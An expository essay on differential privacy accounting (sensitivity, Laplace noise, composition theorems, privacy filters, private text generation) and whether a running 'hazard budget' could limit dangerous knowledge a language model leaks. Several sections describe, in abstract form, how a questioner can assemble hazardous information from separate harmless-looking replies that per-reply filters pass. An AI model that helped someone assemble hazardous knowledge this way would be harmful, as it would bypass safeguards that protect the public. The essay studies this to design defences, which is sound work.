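# Why free-text model answers resist the bounded sensitivity that differential privacy accounting requires

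## How differential privacy keeps a running total, and the idea of a hazard budget

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the answers to database queries can depend on any one person's record. Data holders achieve it by adding controlled randomness to what they publish. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition, which first appeared in 2006 as ε-indistinguishability. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) lists Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn among DP's users, along with the US government, which applied it to the 2020 census.

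Much of DP's appeal is that it keeps a running total of privacy loss. Each answer has a known maximum loss, these maximums add up, and the data holder can stop answering when the total reaches a limit. Companies that run language models face a similar problem, because a model can refuse every plainly dangerous question and still give someone dangerous knowledge through many harmless-looking answers. Whether a running total could cap that risk depends on whether there is a usable maximum for how much one free-text answer can add to it.

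### Why anyone needs a running total

In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) describe a medical database known to contain a certain Mr X. Someone asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each answer is an ordinary statistic about a large group, but subtracting the second from the first reveals whether Mr X has the trait. Fioretto and colleagues give a similar example with salaries. A company with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000, hires a man named Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. The total payroll has risen from $12.5 million to $13.13 million, so Rick earns $630,000.

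A system could keep a history of the questions and refuse any that would complete such a pair, but Dwork and Roth see two difficulties with this defence. A refusal can itself reveal information, and if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether two queries form a dangerous pair.

Under differential privacy, the data holder keeps a running total of the most each answer could reveal about any one person, whatever the questioner already knows or later finds out. This removes the need to search for dangerous combinations of answers. The total still needs a limit, because overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any technique. Dwork and Roth call this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

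### The definition

A DP mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output, such as a number or a table. Run it twice on the same data and it will usually return two different outputs, so each dataset corresponds to a probability distribution over outputs. The definition compares these distributions for neighbouring datasets, meaning two datasets that differ in one record: the hospital's database with Alice in it, say, and the same database without Alice. (Some versions of DP replace one record instead of adding or removing one, which at most doubles the cost.)

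A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The data holder chooses ε as a matter of policy. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 0.1 no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely under one dataset as under a neighbouring one, and at ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72.

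Privacy loss is the logarithm of that ratio for a particular output t:

privacy loss at t = ln( Pr[M(x) = t] / Pr[M(x′) = t] ).

ε is a ceiling on the privacy loss for every output, however unlikely, and every pair of neighbouring databases. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this strictness with a mechanism that publishes each record in full with some small probability, say one in a thousand. Any given person is very likely safe, and a measure of the average difference between the outputs with and without that person would accept the mechanism. But an output containing Alice's record is possible only when she is in the database, so the ratio of its probabilities with and without her is infinite, and the mechanism fails the definition at every finite ε.

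### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

To meet the definition, the data holder needs to know how much there is to hide. The sensitivity of a numerical query f is the most its true answer can change between any two neighbouring datasets:

S(f) = max |f(x) − f(x′)|, over all neighbouring x and x′.

Sensitivity belongs to the query. Policy does not set it, and it does not depend on which dataset the hospital happens to hold.

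The Laplace mechanism computes the true answer and adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical, sharply peaked curve centred on zero. Noise y has density (1/2λ)·exp(−|y|/λ), where λ is the scale, and the mechanism sets

λ = S(f)/ε.

This works because the true answers for neighbouring datasets differ by at most S(f). To publish a value t, the mechanism must add noise equal to the difference between t and the true answer, so the size of the required noise also changes by at most S(f). The density at t therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(S(f)/λ), which is e^ε.

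Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, and the true number is 412. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. With ε = 0.1, the noise has scale 1/0.1 = 10. The published figure will be off by 10 on average, and by more than 30 about one time in twenty, which is probably acceptable for a hospital with thousands of patients.

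Suppose the released count is 420. If Alice is one of the 412, the true count without her is 411. Since 420 is 8 away from 412 and 9 away from 411, it is e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely with Alice's diabetes in the data as without it. A questioner who knew every other patient's diagnosis and thought there was a 50% chance that Alice had diabetes would raise that estimate to 52.5%.

Ten queries of this kind, each with ε = 0.1, have a total ε of 1, so all ten answers together can be at most 2.72 times likelier in one world than in the other. The same questioner could go from 50% to at most about 73%. Dwork and colleagues prove that the ε values add in this way even when the questioner picks each query after reading the earlier answers. Asking the same question ten times and averaging the answers shrinks the noise from a standard deviation of about 14 to about 4.5, but the hospital has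 already counted all ten queries in the total.

If the hospital has set its limit at 1, it refuses the eleventh query. Unlike the refusals that worry Dwork and Roth, this one reveals nothing about the data, because the questioner could have predicted it from the list of queries alone.

### A sum of incomes

A total income is harder to protect than a count. If a town publishes the total income of its residents, one more resident might add $30,000 or $3 billion. Because income has no upper limit, the total has no finite sensitivity, and no noise scale is large enough. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024), written partly at the US Census Bureau, uses income as its example of data with many outlying values. Its mechanisms let the guarantee weaken slowly as a record's influence on the statistics grows, so the largest earners get less protection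 than everyone else.

The more common remedy is clipping, in which the analyst enforces an upper limit on each value instead of assuming one. *Summation and Average Queries*, a post from NIST, the US standards institute, uses latte prices as an example. The analyst counts any latte priced above $10 as a $10 latte, so one sale can change the sum by at most $10. NIST's glossary entry *clipping* applies the term more broadly, to any algorithm that enforces a bound on one user's effect on an aggregate statistic.

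Raising the limit adds noise, while lowering it distorts more of the incomes. Suppose 10,000 residents earn $50,000 on average, for a total of $500 million, and ε stays at 0.1. If the town clips incomes at $200,000, the noise has scale $2 million, or 0.4% of the total. With a limit of $10 million, the scale is $100 million, a fifth of the total. A limit of $20,000 would make the noise tiny, but it would also reduce most of the incomes, and the result would no longer be a good measure of what people earn. The town also can't use the highest income in its records as the limit, because a sensitivity that depends on the data may reveal something about the data.

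*Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that most DP mechanisms need data with known bounds, but real data is messy and often has none, so someone has to impose them. Incomes, at least, are easy to clip, because a clipped income is still a number that can be added to a total.

Differential privacy does not require numerical outputs. Dwork and colleagues extend sensitivity to any kind of output for which a distance can be defined, and as a simple example they release a string of bits by flipping each one with a certain probability. So a language model's answers are not ruled out just because they are text. The harder problem is finding a sensitivity bound for them, like the 1 in the hospital's count or the town's $200,000.

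### Charging answers to a hazard budget

A language model that answers questions about chemistry or computer security can leak information in the same way as the sickle cell counts. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows that answers which look safe individually can together supply hazardous knowledge, and it proposes a bound on the total leakage. A filter that checks each reply separately misses what the replies reveal together, as does a rule that allows only questions about large groups.

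Secrets placed in a model's prompt leak in a related way. According to *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), a model that correctly refuses to reveal a secret still leaks some information about it through its harmless outputs, so the privacy loss from those outputs is not zero.

A hazard budget would apply the same accounting to hazardous knowledge. The provider sets a cap H on the total it is willing to release, assigns each reply i an amount h_i for the most that reply could release, and stops answering before h_1 + h_2 + … exceeds H. Like the hospital, it would not have to guess anyone's intentions or foresee which answers are dangerous together, but it would also cut off a chemistry student who asks the same questions as a poisoner. This works only if h_i is a true maximum. If a single reply can release more than its h_i, keeping the sum below H no longer guarantees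 that the total released stays below H.

Researchers have already built budgets of this kind for text, but to control other risks. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) spends a "global safety budget" step by step as a model writes, to limit the risk that it reproduces copyrighted work. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) keeps a "leakage ledger" for people who want help from a cloud model without exposing a private document. At each position in the answer, software on the user's side measures how much the private material shifts the probabilities of what comes next, deducts that amount from the budget, and limits the shift to what remains.

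The ledger's unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A random six-digit code carries 13.8 nats. If an answer has a budget of 4 nats, the cloud model's operator has at most a 0.34 chance of guessing the code from it. Budgets add across answers, so three answers about the same document have a total budget of 12 nats. The same kind of bound then allows a chance of about 0.89, so the per-answer cap may offer little protection.

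It also matters whose total the provider keeps. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy accounting for systems that look up documents before they answer, warns that a budget for one response doesn't cover a whole deployment, since under the basic rule the privacy loss from a hundred responses can be a hundred times the loss from one. DP keeps the total for each person in the data, not for each person asking. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish at ε, someone in both databases faces a total of 2ε. A hazard budget for each account would miss ten people who open ten accounts and pool their answers, while a single budget for all accounts would probably run out very quickly on a service with millions of users.

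### What the transfer needs

For a hazard budget to carry a guarantee like the hospital's, rather than just a running score, it needs four things.

1. A pair of worlds to compare. The hospital has its database with Alice and its database without her. For a hazard, somebody has to say what the other world is. It might be a model that never learned the dangerous material, or a questioner who never read the reply, and these choices lead to different guarantees.

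2. A bound that holds for every prompt and every reply. The hospital's 1 follows from what counting is, so nobody has to inspect the data or know who is asking. The town gets its bound by clipping. A free-text reply can be a polite refusal or the one missing step in a dangerous procedure, and it is not obvious how to clip it and still have an answer worth reading.

3. Randomness in the reply. As Dwork and colleagues point out, a deterministic mechanism cannot satisfy DP unless it ignores the data altogether. If one dataset always gives exactly 412 and its neighbour exactly 411, a single answer tells them apart for certain. Language models usually do choose their words at random, which helps, but it isn't enough. Any reply that is possible in one world must also be possible in the other, with a probability that is not too different.

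4. A rule for adding. Plenty of reasonable-sounding protections have none. An older method called k-anonymity blurs a table until each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others on details such as age and postcode. Fioretto and colleagues give an example with two tables, each of which hides a woman named Marcia in a group of four. Only one combination of age range, postcode area and credit score appears in both tables, and anyone who knows that Marcia is in both can read off her score. A charge for hazardous knowledge would need a rule that rules out surprises of this sort, and that still holds when the questioner reads each reply before writing the next prompt.

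## Why the losses add up

The hospital's ten privacy losses of 0.1 validly add up to 1 because DP measures the loss from each answer with all the earlier answers held fixed. The proof is short, and it requires the worst-case bound to hold for more than one thing at once.

### The proof

A questioner sends the hospital k queries and receives the replies y_1, y_2, …, y_k, which together form a transcript. The questioner may use any method to pick each query and may base it on the earlier replies. Let x be the database with Alice in it, and x′ the same database without her.

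Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, starts from an ordinary rule of probability. The chance of a whole transcript is the chance of the first reply, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

Pr[y_1, …, y_k] = Pr[y_1] · Pr[y_2 given y_1] · … · Pr[y_k given y_1, …, y_{k−1}].

This holds under x and under x′. Dividing one product by the other and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

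total privacy loss = L_1 + L_2 + … + L_k,

where L_j is the privacy loss from reply y_j, given the same earlier replies y_1, …, y_{j−1} under x and x′.

This argument holds even when the replies depend on one another. Each comparison holds the earlier replies fixed, so it compares the same query run on two databases. If the questioner tosses a coin to choose between two queries, the coin's probabilities are the same for both databases, so they cancel in the ratio.

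The next step replaces each L_j with its worst-case cap, ε_j. The cap has to hold for every reply, because the transcript may contain a very unlikely one. It has to hold after every possible set of earlier replies, because the questioner may have used them to find the most revealing query. And it has to hold for every pair of neighbouring databases, because the hospital can't assume anything about the other patients or about which patient the questioner is after. If the caps meet all three conditions, the total loss is at most ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_k, a result called basic composition.

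The bound holds whatever else the questioner knows, as long as they don't know the noise itself. By Bayes' rule, the questioner's odds on x over x′ after reading the transcript are their odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the transcript's probabilities under x and x′. Newspaper stories, gossip and other hospitals' tables affect the odds beforehand. They can make those odds very high, but the transcript can't multiply them by more than e raised to the total ε.

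The actual loss can be well below the worst-case sum. The hospital's published diabetes count of 420 has a loss of +0.1, because it favours the database with Alice in it. Suppose the questioner then asks how many of the diabetics are over 60. The true answer is 230 with Alice and 229 without her, and the hospital publishes 221. This is closer to 229, so it favours the database without Alice, and the loss is −0.1. The two losses cancel, so the questioner has learned nothing about whether Alice is in the database. The hospital still counts a loss of 0.2, because both replies could have favoured the same database.

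### Getting a smaller total from the same answers

Under the strict definition, the hospital can't guarantee a total loss below the sum of the bounds on each reply. Steinke (2022) proves this in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* with a case like the hospital's. If Alice belongs to all k counts and every published figure is above the true one, each reply has a loss of exactly ε and the total is exactly kε. But with 100 counts, the probability that every figure is too high is 2^−100, or less than one in 10^30.

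A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, allows for such rare events by adding a small number δ to the definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

δ is roughly the probability that the protection fails, and Steinke suggests keeping it at one in a million or less. It also affects the promise about outside knowledge. According to *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy* (2008), that promise remains meaningful when δ is smaller than about ε²/n, where n is the number of records. For a release with ε = 0.1 from a database of 10,000 patients, that is one in a million.

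With this allowance, a theorem that Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010 gives a smaller total. If each of k answers is ε-differentially private, all of them together are (ε_total, δ)-differentially private, with

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each and δ = 10^−6, advanced composition gives a total ε of about 6.3, compared with 10 by simple addition. The first term contributes about 5.26 and the second about 1.05.

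Neither total protects Alice well. Under a total of 6.3, a questioner who began 50% sure could become 99.8% sure. Advanced composition is more useful for deciding how much noise to add. To keep the total at 1 over 100 counts, simple addition requires ε = 0.01 for each count, which means noise of scale 100. Advanced composition allows about 0.018 for each, which cuts the noise scale to about 54. It doesn't help in short conversations. At ε = 0.1 per answer and δ = 10^−6, simple addition gives the lower total for up to 34 answers.

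*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Rothblum, 2016) explains the formula by treating the loss as a random quantity. The second term bounds the average total loss over all k answers, and the first allows for a total above that average. The paper also shows that the average is at most half the earlier bound, which lowers the total in this example to about 5.8. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) derives the best possible bound.

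The proof requires the average loss to be small, and Steinke explains why it always is for DP answers. Suppose every reply were e^ε times likelier under x than under x′. The probabilities under x′ add up to 1, so those under x would add up to e^ε, which is impossible. Replies that are likelier under x must therefore be offset by others that are likelier under x′. With a little more work, this gives an average loss of at most ε²/2 per answer. At ε = 0.1, that is 0.005, a twentieth of the cap.

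Randomised response, in which the hospital reports a yes-or-no fact about Alice but sometimes flips it, comes very close to this limit. At ε = 0.1, the report is true 52.5% of the time and false 47.5%, so the loss is +0.1 slightly more often than −0.1. Over 100 independent reports, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. A total of 6.3 would be almost six standard deviations above the average.

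### Why a small average is not enough

The proof also requires a cap on each loss, because the allowance for bad luck comes from a theorem about sums of bounded quantities. Without the cap, the loss from one answer can exceed the losses from all the others combined.

Suppose each answer has a one in a thousand chance of a loss of 10, and otherwise has a loss slightly below zero. The average loss is about 0.009, which is below the formula's allowance of 0.0105 per answer. But over 100 answers, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one has a loss of 10 and pushes the total above 6.3. With the cap, the theorem limits the chance of exceeding 6.3 to one in a million.

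The mechanism that occasionally publishes someone's record in full, which Smith calls "name and shame", is more extreme because even its average loss is infinite. It can still satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the probability of publishing is at most δ.

The cap may have rare exceptions, but someone has to prove how rare they are, and their probabilities add up across answers. If each of 100 answers has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cap, the chance that at least one does is up to one in 10,000, and the cap holds otherwise. A provider with a hazard budget would need a similar proof about its model, because knowing that a typical reply gives away very little isn't enough.

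When the questioner can choose each query after seeing earlier replies, the limits on the average and maximum privacy loss must hold whatever those replies were. Steinke's proof for adaptive queries therefore bounds the loss from the second reply by assuming the worst possible first reply.

### Two empty replies that give away a secret

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the provider measures it one answer at a time, the values do not add up to the total for all the answers, even though mutual information seems like a natural unit for a hazard budget.

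Suppose a secret is a single bit S, and a questioner thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely. The system tosses a fair coin to get another bit, R, and gives R as its first reply. Its second reply is S XOR R, which equals S if R is 0 and the opposite of S if R is 1.

The first reply is a fair coin toss, and the second is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever S is. Each reply on its own therefore reveals 0 bits about S. Measuring the replies separately and adding the results would give a total of 0, even though anyone who has both replies can work out S.

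The correct total is the information in the first reply plus the information in the second given the first. Here that is 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is the whole secret. DP accounting also conditions on earlier replies. If the first reply was 0, the second is certain to be 0 when S = 0 and certain to be 1 when S = 1. The ratio of the second reply's probabilities under the two secrets is therefore infinite, and no finite ε can bound it. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) requires each new answer to satisfy the usual DP inequality given the outputs so far, a property it calls "conditional differential privacy".

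DP accounting would also give the wrong total privacy loss if someone analysed the second reply by itself. While R stays hidden, S XOR R has the same distribution for either value of S, so it satisfies DP with ε = 0. The hospital avoids this error by drawing fresh noise for every count and never publishing the noise.

Language models draw on the same facts in one reply after another, although they don't usually reveal their random numbers. Suppose the dangerous detail is the temperature at which some process has to run. In one reply, a model describes this temperature as 40 degrees above the melting point of a certain alloy. In another conversation, apparently about metalwork, the model gives the alloy's melting point. A questioner who doesn't already know the melting point learns little about the temperature from the first reply alone and nothing from the second alone, but can work out the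 exact temperature from the two together.

The melting point serves as R. It isn't random, since the model may give the same number every time, but the questioner doesn't know it beforehand, so a measure of what the questioner learns has to treat it as uncertain. Whichever reply comes second completes the secret and should account for most of the privacy loss. That reply may well be the one about metalwork, which a filter checking it alone would have no reason to block.

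A DP comparison would count a privacy loss from the first reply. Its probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness, not from the questioner's ignorance, so it would hold the melting point fixed and change only the process temperature. The phrase "40 degrees above" would then have to change too. This approach is safe because the questioner may have a table of melting points, but it uses up the privacy budget faster because clues that most people couldn't use still count in full.

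It isn't always possible to hold everything else fixed, because some facts don't vary separately. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* that the standard guarantee breaks down when records are correlated, because one person's information can then have a larger effect than the mechanism was designed to hide. A dangerous detail that follows from several ordinary facts would cause the same problem.

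### Anonymised tables that fail together

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) measured how often attacks like the one on Marcia's credit score succeed.

Researchers used two census datasets, Adult with 30,162 people and IPUMS with 70,187, and treated occupation as the sensitive detail. From each dataset, they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common and applied k-anonymity to each sample separately. The attacker finds the group of matching records that a person belongs to in each table and keeps only the occupations that appear in both groups.

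With groups of at least five, this left only one possible occupation for about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. It left four or fewer for about 95% of those in IPUMS.

These figures assume that the attacker can always find the right group. For one of the anonymisation methods, a simple rule of thumb found it about 70% of the time. Larger groups also made the attack less successful. However, Ganta and colleagues tried only a very simple attack, and when the groups were small, it was considerably more successful with three or four tables than with two.

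Stricter versions of the method still allowed many breaches. One of them, ℓ-diversity, requires varied sensitive values in each group, but two varied lists may still have only one entry in common. The stricter versions also made the data less useful by enlarging the groups. With a minimum group size of ten, the average group in IPUMS grew from 45 people to about 450 under ℓ-diversity and nearly 1,300 under t-closeness.

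Ganta and colleagues say they are not exposing a flaw in these schemes, because nobody designed the schemes for data that several organisations release independently. But people do appear in more than one database, and an organisation often has no way of knowing what others have published. Under differential privacy, the losses from separate releases add up even when the organisations don't know about each other's releases.

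### When the questioner also affects the charges

The hospital deducts 0.1 from its budget for every count, so it knows every deduction before the first query arrives. A provider with a hazard budget probably wouldn't know its deductions in advance, because the deduction for each reply would depend on the prompt, and the questioner writes each prompt after reading the earlier replies.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) point out in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that earlier composition theorems let the questioner choose the queries freely, but fix the number of queries and the ε for each one in advance. They define a privacy filter, which checks the ε values of the queries so far and the next query, and halts before the total privacy loss can exceed a preset limit. They also define a privacy odometer, which keeps a running bound on the loss without a preset limit.

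For basic composition, the hospital can use the obvious filter, which adds up the ε values as the questioner chooses them and ends the conversation before the sum exceeds the limit. Each L_j is at most ε_j, even if ε_j depends on the earlier replies, so the total loss stays within the limit however the conversation goes.

Putting the chosen values into the advanced formula is not safe in the same way. The formula gives a bound that is very likely to hold after a fixed number of queries, but the total loss drifts up and down along the way, and a questioner who can see it drifting may be able to stop at an unusually high point. Rogers and colleagues found a filter that is nearly as good as advanced composition but has larger constants, and Whitehouse and colleagues later removed most of that penalty. Their filter halts before

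√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε_j²) + ½Σε_j²

exceeds the limit, where the sums include the next query. What matters is now the sum of the squared charges, which makes small charges very cheap. A limit of 5.76 with δ = 10^−6 pays for 100 answers at ε = 0.1. After 50 of them, the questioner could switch to answers at ε = 0.05 and get 200 more. Under simple addition with a limit of 10, the same switch would give only 100 more.

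The latest work shows that finer accounting can fail when the questioner adapts. For noise from a normal distribution, Smith and Thakurta (2022) prove in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* that adaptive charges need no larger budget than charges fixed in advance. But the most exact methods replace the single number ε with a full description of how the loss is distributed. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, and Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, independently prove that a filter that combines these descriptions query by query can exceed its budget.

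Tran and colleagues trace the failure to pairs of queries in which neither is more private than the other in every respect. For example, one might better limit false accusations and the other missed detections. A questioner who waits for the first reply before choosing between them can learn more than the filter allowed for either choice. For an ordinary (ε, δ) budget, though, Regehr and colleagues show that the true parameters are worse than the intended ones by at most a poly-logarithmic factor, which grows very slowly.

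*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) warns that conditioning on the outputs that actually occurred can violate DP. A provider may therefore break the guarantee if it reads each reply first and deducts from the privacy budget only for what the reply revealed, so that a chemistry student with harmless answers uses almost none. Suppose "name and shame" has one chance in a thousand of publishing Alice's record on each run. The probability that her record is out after 1,000 runs is 63%, but the provider would deduct nothing until it was published, which is too late. The hospital instead deducts its 0.1 before it draws the noise, even if the count it then publishes reveals nothing about Alice to the questioner.

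## What differential privacy protects in text, and why a hazard is different

A data holder can set the privacy loss for a piece of text before a model writes it, just as the hospital sets 0.1 for a count. Several systems now produce whole pages with a proven ε. Their guarantee limits how much any one private document can affect the text. This works well for medical notes but poorly for hazardous knowledge, because the same dangerous fact usually appears in many documents.

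### The cost of one token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score (a logit) and chooses the next token at random, favouring high scores.

Suppose a hospital wants invented discharge summaries that resemble its real ones. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, run the model on B real summaries in parallel, with one summary in each prompt. This gives B scores for every possible next token. They clip each score to the range from −C to C, much as the town clipped its incomes, and average the B scores for each token. The next token is then v with probability

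Pr[v] = exp(a(v)/τ) / Σ exp(a(u)/τ),

where a(v) is the average score of v and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The temperature, τ, makes the choice more random as it rises. All B runs continue from the chosen token.

Replacing one summary can move its score for a token from −C to C at most, so the average moves by at most 2C/B. The top of the fraction therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(2C/(Bτ)). The bottom is a sum of terms of the same form, so it changes by no more than that factor either. If the two move in opposite directions, the factors multiply, and the privacy loss can reach

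4C/(Bτ) per token.

*Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) proves the general version. If no score can move by more than Δ, the privacy loss is at most 2Δ/τ per token, and the losses add up over the length of the reply. The cap meets all the conditions for basic composition. It also covers the length of the reply, because the model stops by choosing a special end token.

With C = 10, B = 100 and τ = 1, the privacy loss is at most 0.4 per token, or 200 for a reply of 500 tokens. Advanced composition lowers this bound to about 145 at δ = 10^−6. A better analysis splits the loss at each token into two parts: the change in the chosen token's average score, which lies between −0.2 and +0.2, and a term from the denominator, which is the same for every token. The possible losses at one step therefore lie in a window 0.4 wide, whereas the definition of DP alone would allow anything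 from −0.4 to +0.4.

For a quantity confined to such a window, standard results limit the average loss to 0.4²/8 = 0.02 and the standard deviation to 0.2. Over 500 tokens, the average total is at most 10 and the standard deviation at most about 4.5. Allowing for bad luck with a probability of one in a million adds √(2 ln 10^6), or about 5.3, standard deviations, which is 23.5. The total is 33.5. In the form that Amin and colleagues use, for T tokens,

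ρ = T · ½ · (2C/(Bτ))² and ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)),

which gives ρ = 10 here. Their own theorem is about adding or removing a summary, which moves the average half as far, and on that basis the total would be about 14.

An ε of 33.5 is a bound, but it allows replacing one summary with another to make a reply up to 350 trillion times more likely. To reach ε = 1 with the same clipping, the hospital would need about 2,400 real summaries for each invented one, and would have to run the model that many times for every token.

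Amin and colleagues also run the model on a prompt with no private text. When that run's probabilities are close enough to the private average, they take the next token from it. The check uses a little of the privacy budget, but the public tokens use none beyond that. In highly structured data, as few as 20% of the tokens had to come from the private average. Earlier methods of this type produced fewer than ten examples at a reasonable ε, while this one produced thousands.

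### Longer text from fewer documents

Clipping whole scores at 10 spends most of the budget on ordinary English. A model gives "the" a high score after "in" whether or not anyone shows it a discharge summary. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, therefore clip only the difference that each private document makes:

a(v) = public score of v + average of clip(private score of v − public score of v).

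Replacing a document with a blank page makes its difference zero, so the average over B documents moves by at most C/B, where C is the clipping limit. In the medical data, the differences were spread about a tenth as widely as the scores. A limit of about 1 left more than 95% of the differences unclipped, while plain clipping needed a limit of about 8. The lower limit allows roughly the same quality at the same ε with an eighth as many documents.

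Text also reads better if the model chooses only among the most likely tokens, say the top 100, because a large vocabulary contains thousands of poor choices. But if the private documents determine the list, removing one document can take a token off it. That token's probability drops to zero, so the privacy loss is infinite. InvisibleInk takes its list from the public scores and lowers the cut-off by 2C/B, which is enough to include any token that a single document could have added. In practice this lengthens the list by about ten tokens.

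Vinod and colleagues tested InvisibleInk by generating 1,000 synthetic discharge summaries with TinyLLaMA, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a body of generated text resembles real text. At ε = 10 and δ = 10^−6, InvisibleInk scored about 71–74% with 8 to 16 runs of the model per token. The method of Amin and colleagues needed 64 to 128 runs to score 70–72%, even though the comparison assumed half its true sensitivity. Vinod and colleagues report that generating good long text with InvisibleInk takes less than four to eight times the computation of ordinary generation.

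However, the gain from the private documents was small. With no private text, the same model scored 68.56%. At ε = 1 and with seven documents per summary, InvisibleInk scored 66.9%, so the documents apparently contributed nothing measurable. Even ε = 10 is a loose guarantee, since it allows an output's probability to change by a factor of about 22,000. The guarantee also covers only the documents in the prompts, so the model can still reveal anything it memorised in training.

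### What privacy costs in theory

Two papers from 2026 study how much privacy limits performance, without reference to any particular model. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats a language as a set of valid strings. An adversary picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one. After some point, the generator must produce only new strings that belong to the language. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that an ε-DP generator can do this for every countable collection, and that the privacy guarantee holds even if an observer sees all of its outputs.

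For some collections of k languages, a private generator needs on the order of k/ε examples to succeed by a fixed time whichever language the adversary chose, while a generator without privacy needs only one. For 1,000 languages and ε = 0.1, the private generator needs roughly 10,000 examples.

Identifying the language that the examples come from is harder than generating strings in it. No ε-DP algorithm can always identify the language if two languages in the collection share infinitely many strings and one has only finitely many strings that the other lacks. The adversary can space the examples that distinguish the two languages so far apart that a private algorithm keeps missing them. If the examples arrive at random instead, privacy does not affect which collections an algorithm can identify.

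Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, also assume random examples and study how fast errors decrease as the number of examples grows. For identification, privacy does not slow the decrease at any fixed ε. For generation, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of examples. When ε is below 1, privacy multiplies the exponent by a factor of order ε at worst, if a certain bound on the problem is public. An ε of 0.1 might therefore require about ten times as many examples.

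In these results, the generator is supposed to learn the language, and privacy protects only the individual strings. The theorem of Mehrotra and colleagues would also apply to a language whose valid strings were workable recipes for a poison. Given enough examples, the generator would write new recipes, and the full privacy guarantee would still hold for each recipe it had learned from.

### A fact that every document contains

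The averaging method shows how this happens. Suppose the next token must be a temperature, either 180 or 200, and C is 10, so that a document can favour one of them by at most 20 points. If one document out of 100 gives the figure as 180 and favours it by the full 20 points, while the other 99 favour neither, the average favours 180 by 0.2 points. The model then writes 180 with a probability of 55%, compared with 50% without that document.

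If all 100 documents give 180, the average favours 180 over 200 by 20, and the chance of writing 200 is about two in a billion. Replacing one document with another that gives 200 reduces the margin to 19.6. This barely changes the probability of writing 180, so the privacy loss from writing it is close to zero. The mechanism can publish the figure while maintaining the privacy guarantee for every document.

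*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) found signs of the same effect in a system that combines the predictions of several models. The system uses a different guarantee, PAC privacy, which limits how often an attacker can tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The measured leakage was about 17% of the amount deducted from the privacy budget, which is consistent with no privacy loss wherever all the models agree. This explanation is plausible but not proved, because the two measurements came from different set-ups.

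DP is meant to allow the release of what the records have in common. A medical study has to be able to report that smoking causes cancer, even though this changes what an insurer believes about every smoker. Dangerous facts are usually common to many records too. If a process works at 180 degrees, the textbooks, patents and laboratory notebooks that describe it will tend to give that temperature because it is correct. The usual guarantee is more useful for exceptions, such as a newly discovered software flaw that only one report describes.

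### Terry Gross's height

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger definition, which would forbid the disclosure itself, whatever its source. Under this definition, access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this standard in general.

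In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her exact height from the published average. The hint alone reveals relatively little, and her height can be learned even if she isn't in the database.

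The proof generalizes this to any release from which a reader reliably learns some hard-to-guess information w. Let y be a secret, and let r be a string of random-looking bits, as long as y, computed from w. The reader is given y XOR r as a hint. As with the two empty replies that gave away S, the hint is useless alone, but a reader who also has the release can compute r and recover y. Adding noise doesn't prevent this if the release is still useful, because error-correcting techniques can extract the same r from slightly different versions of w.

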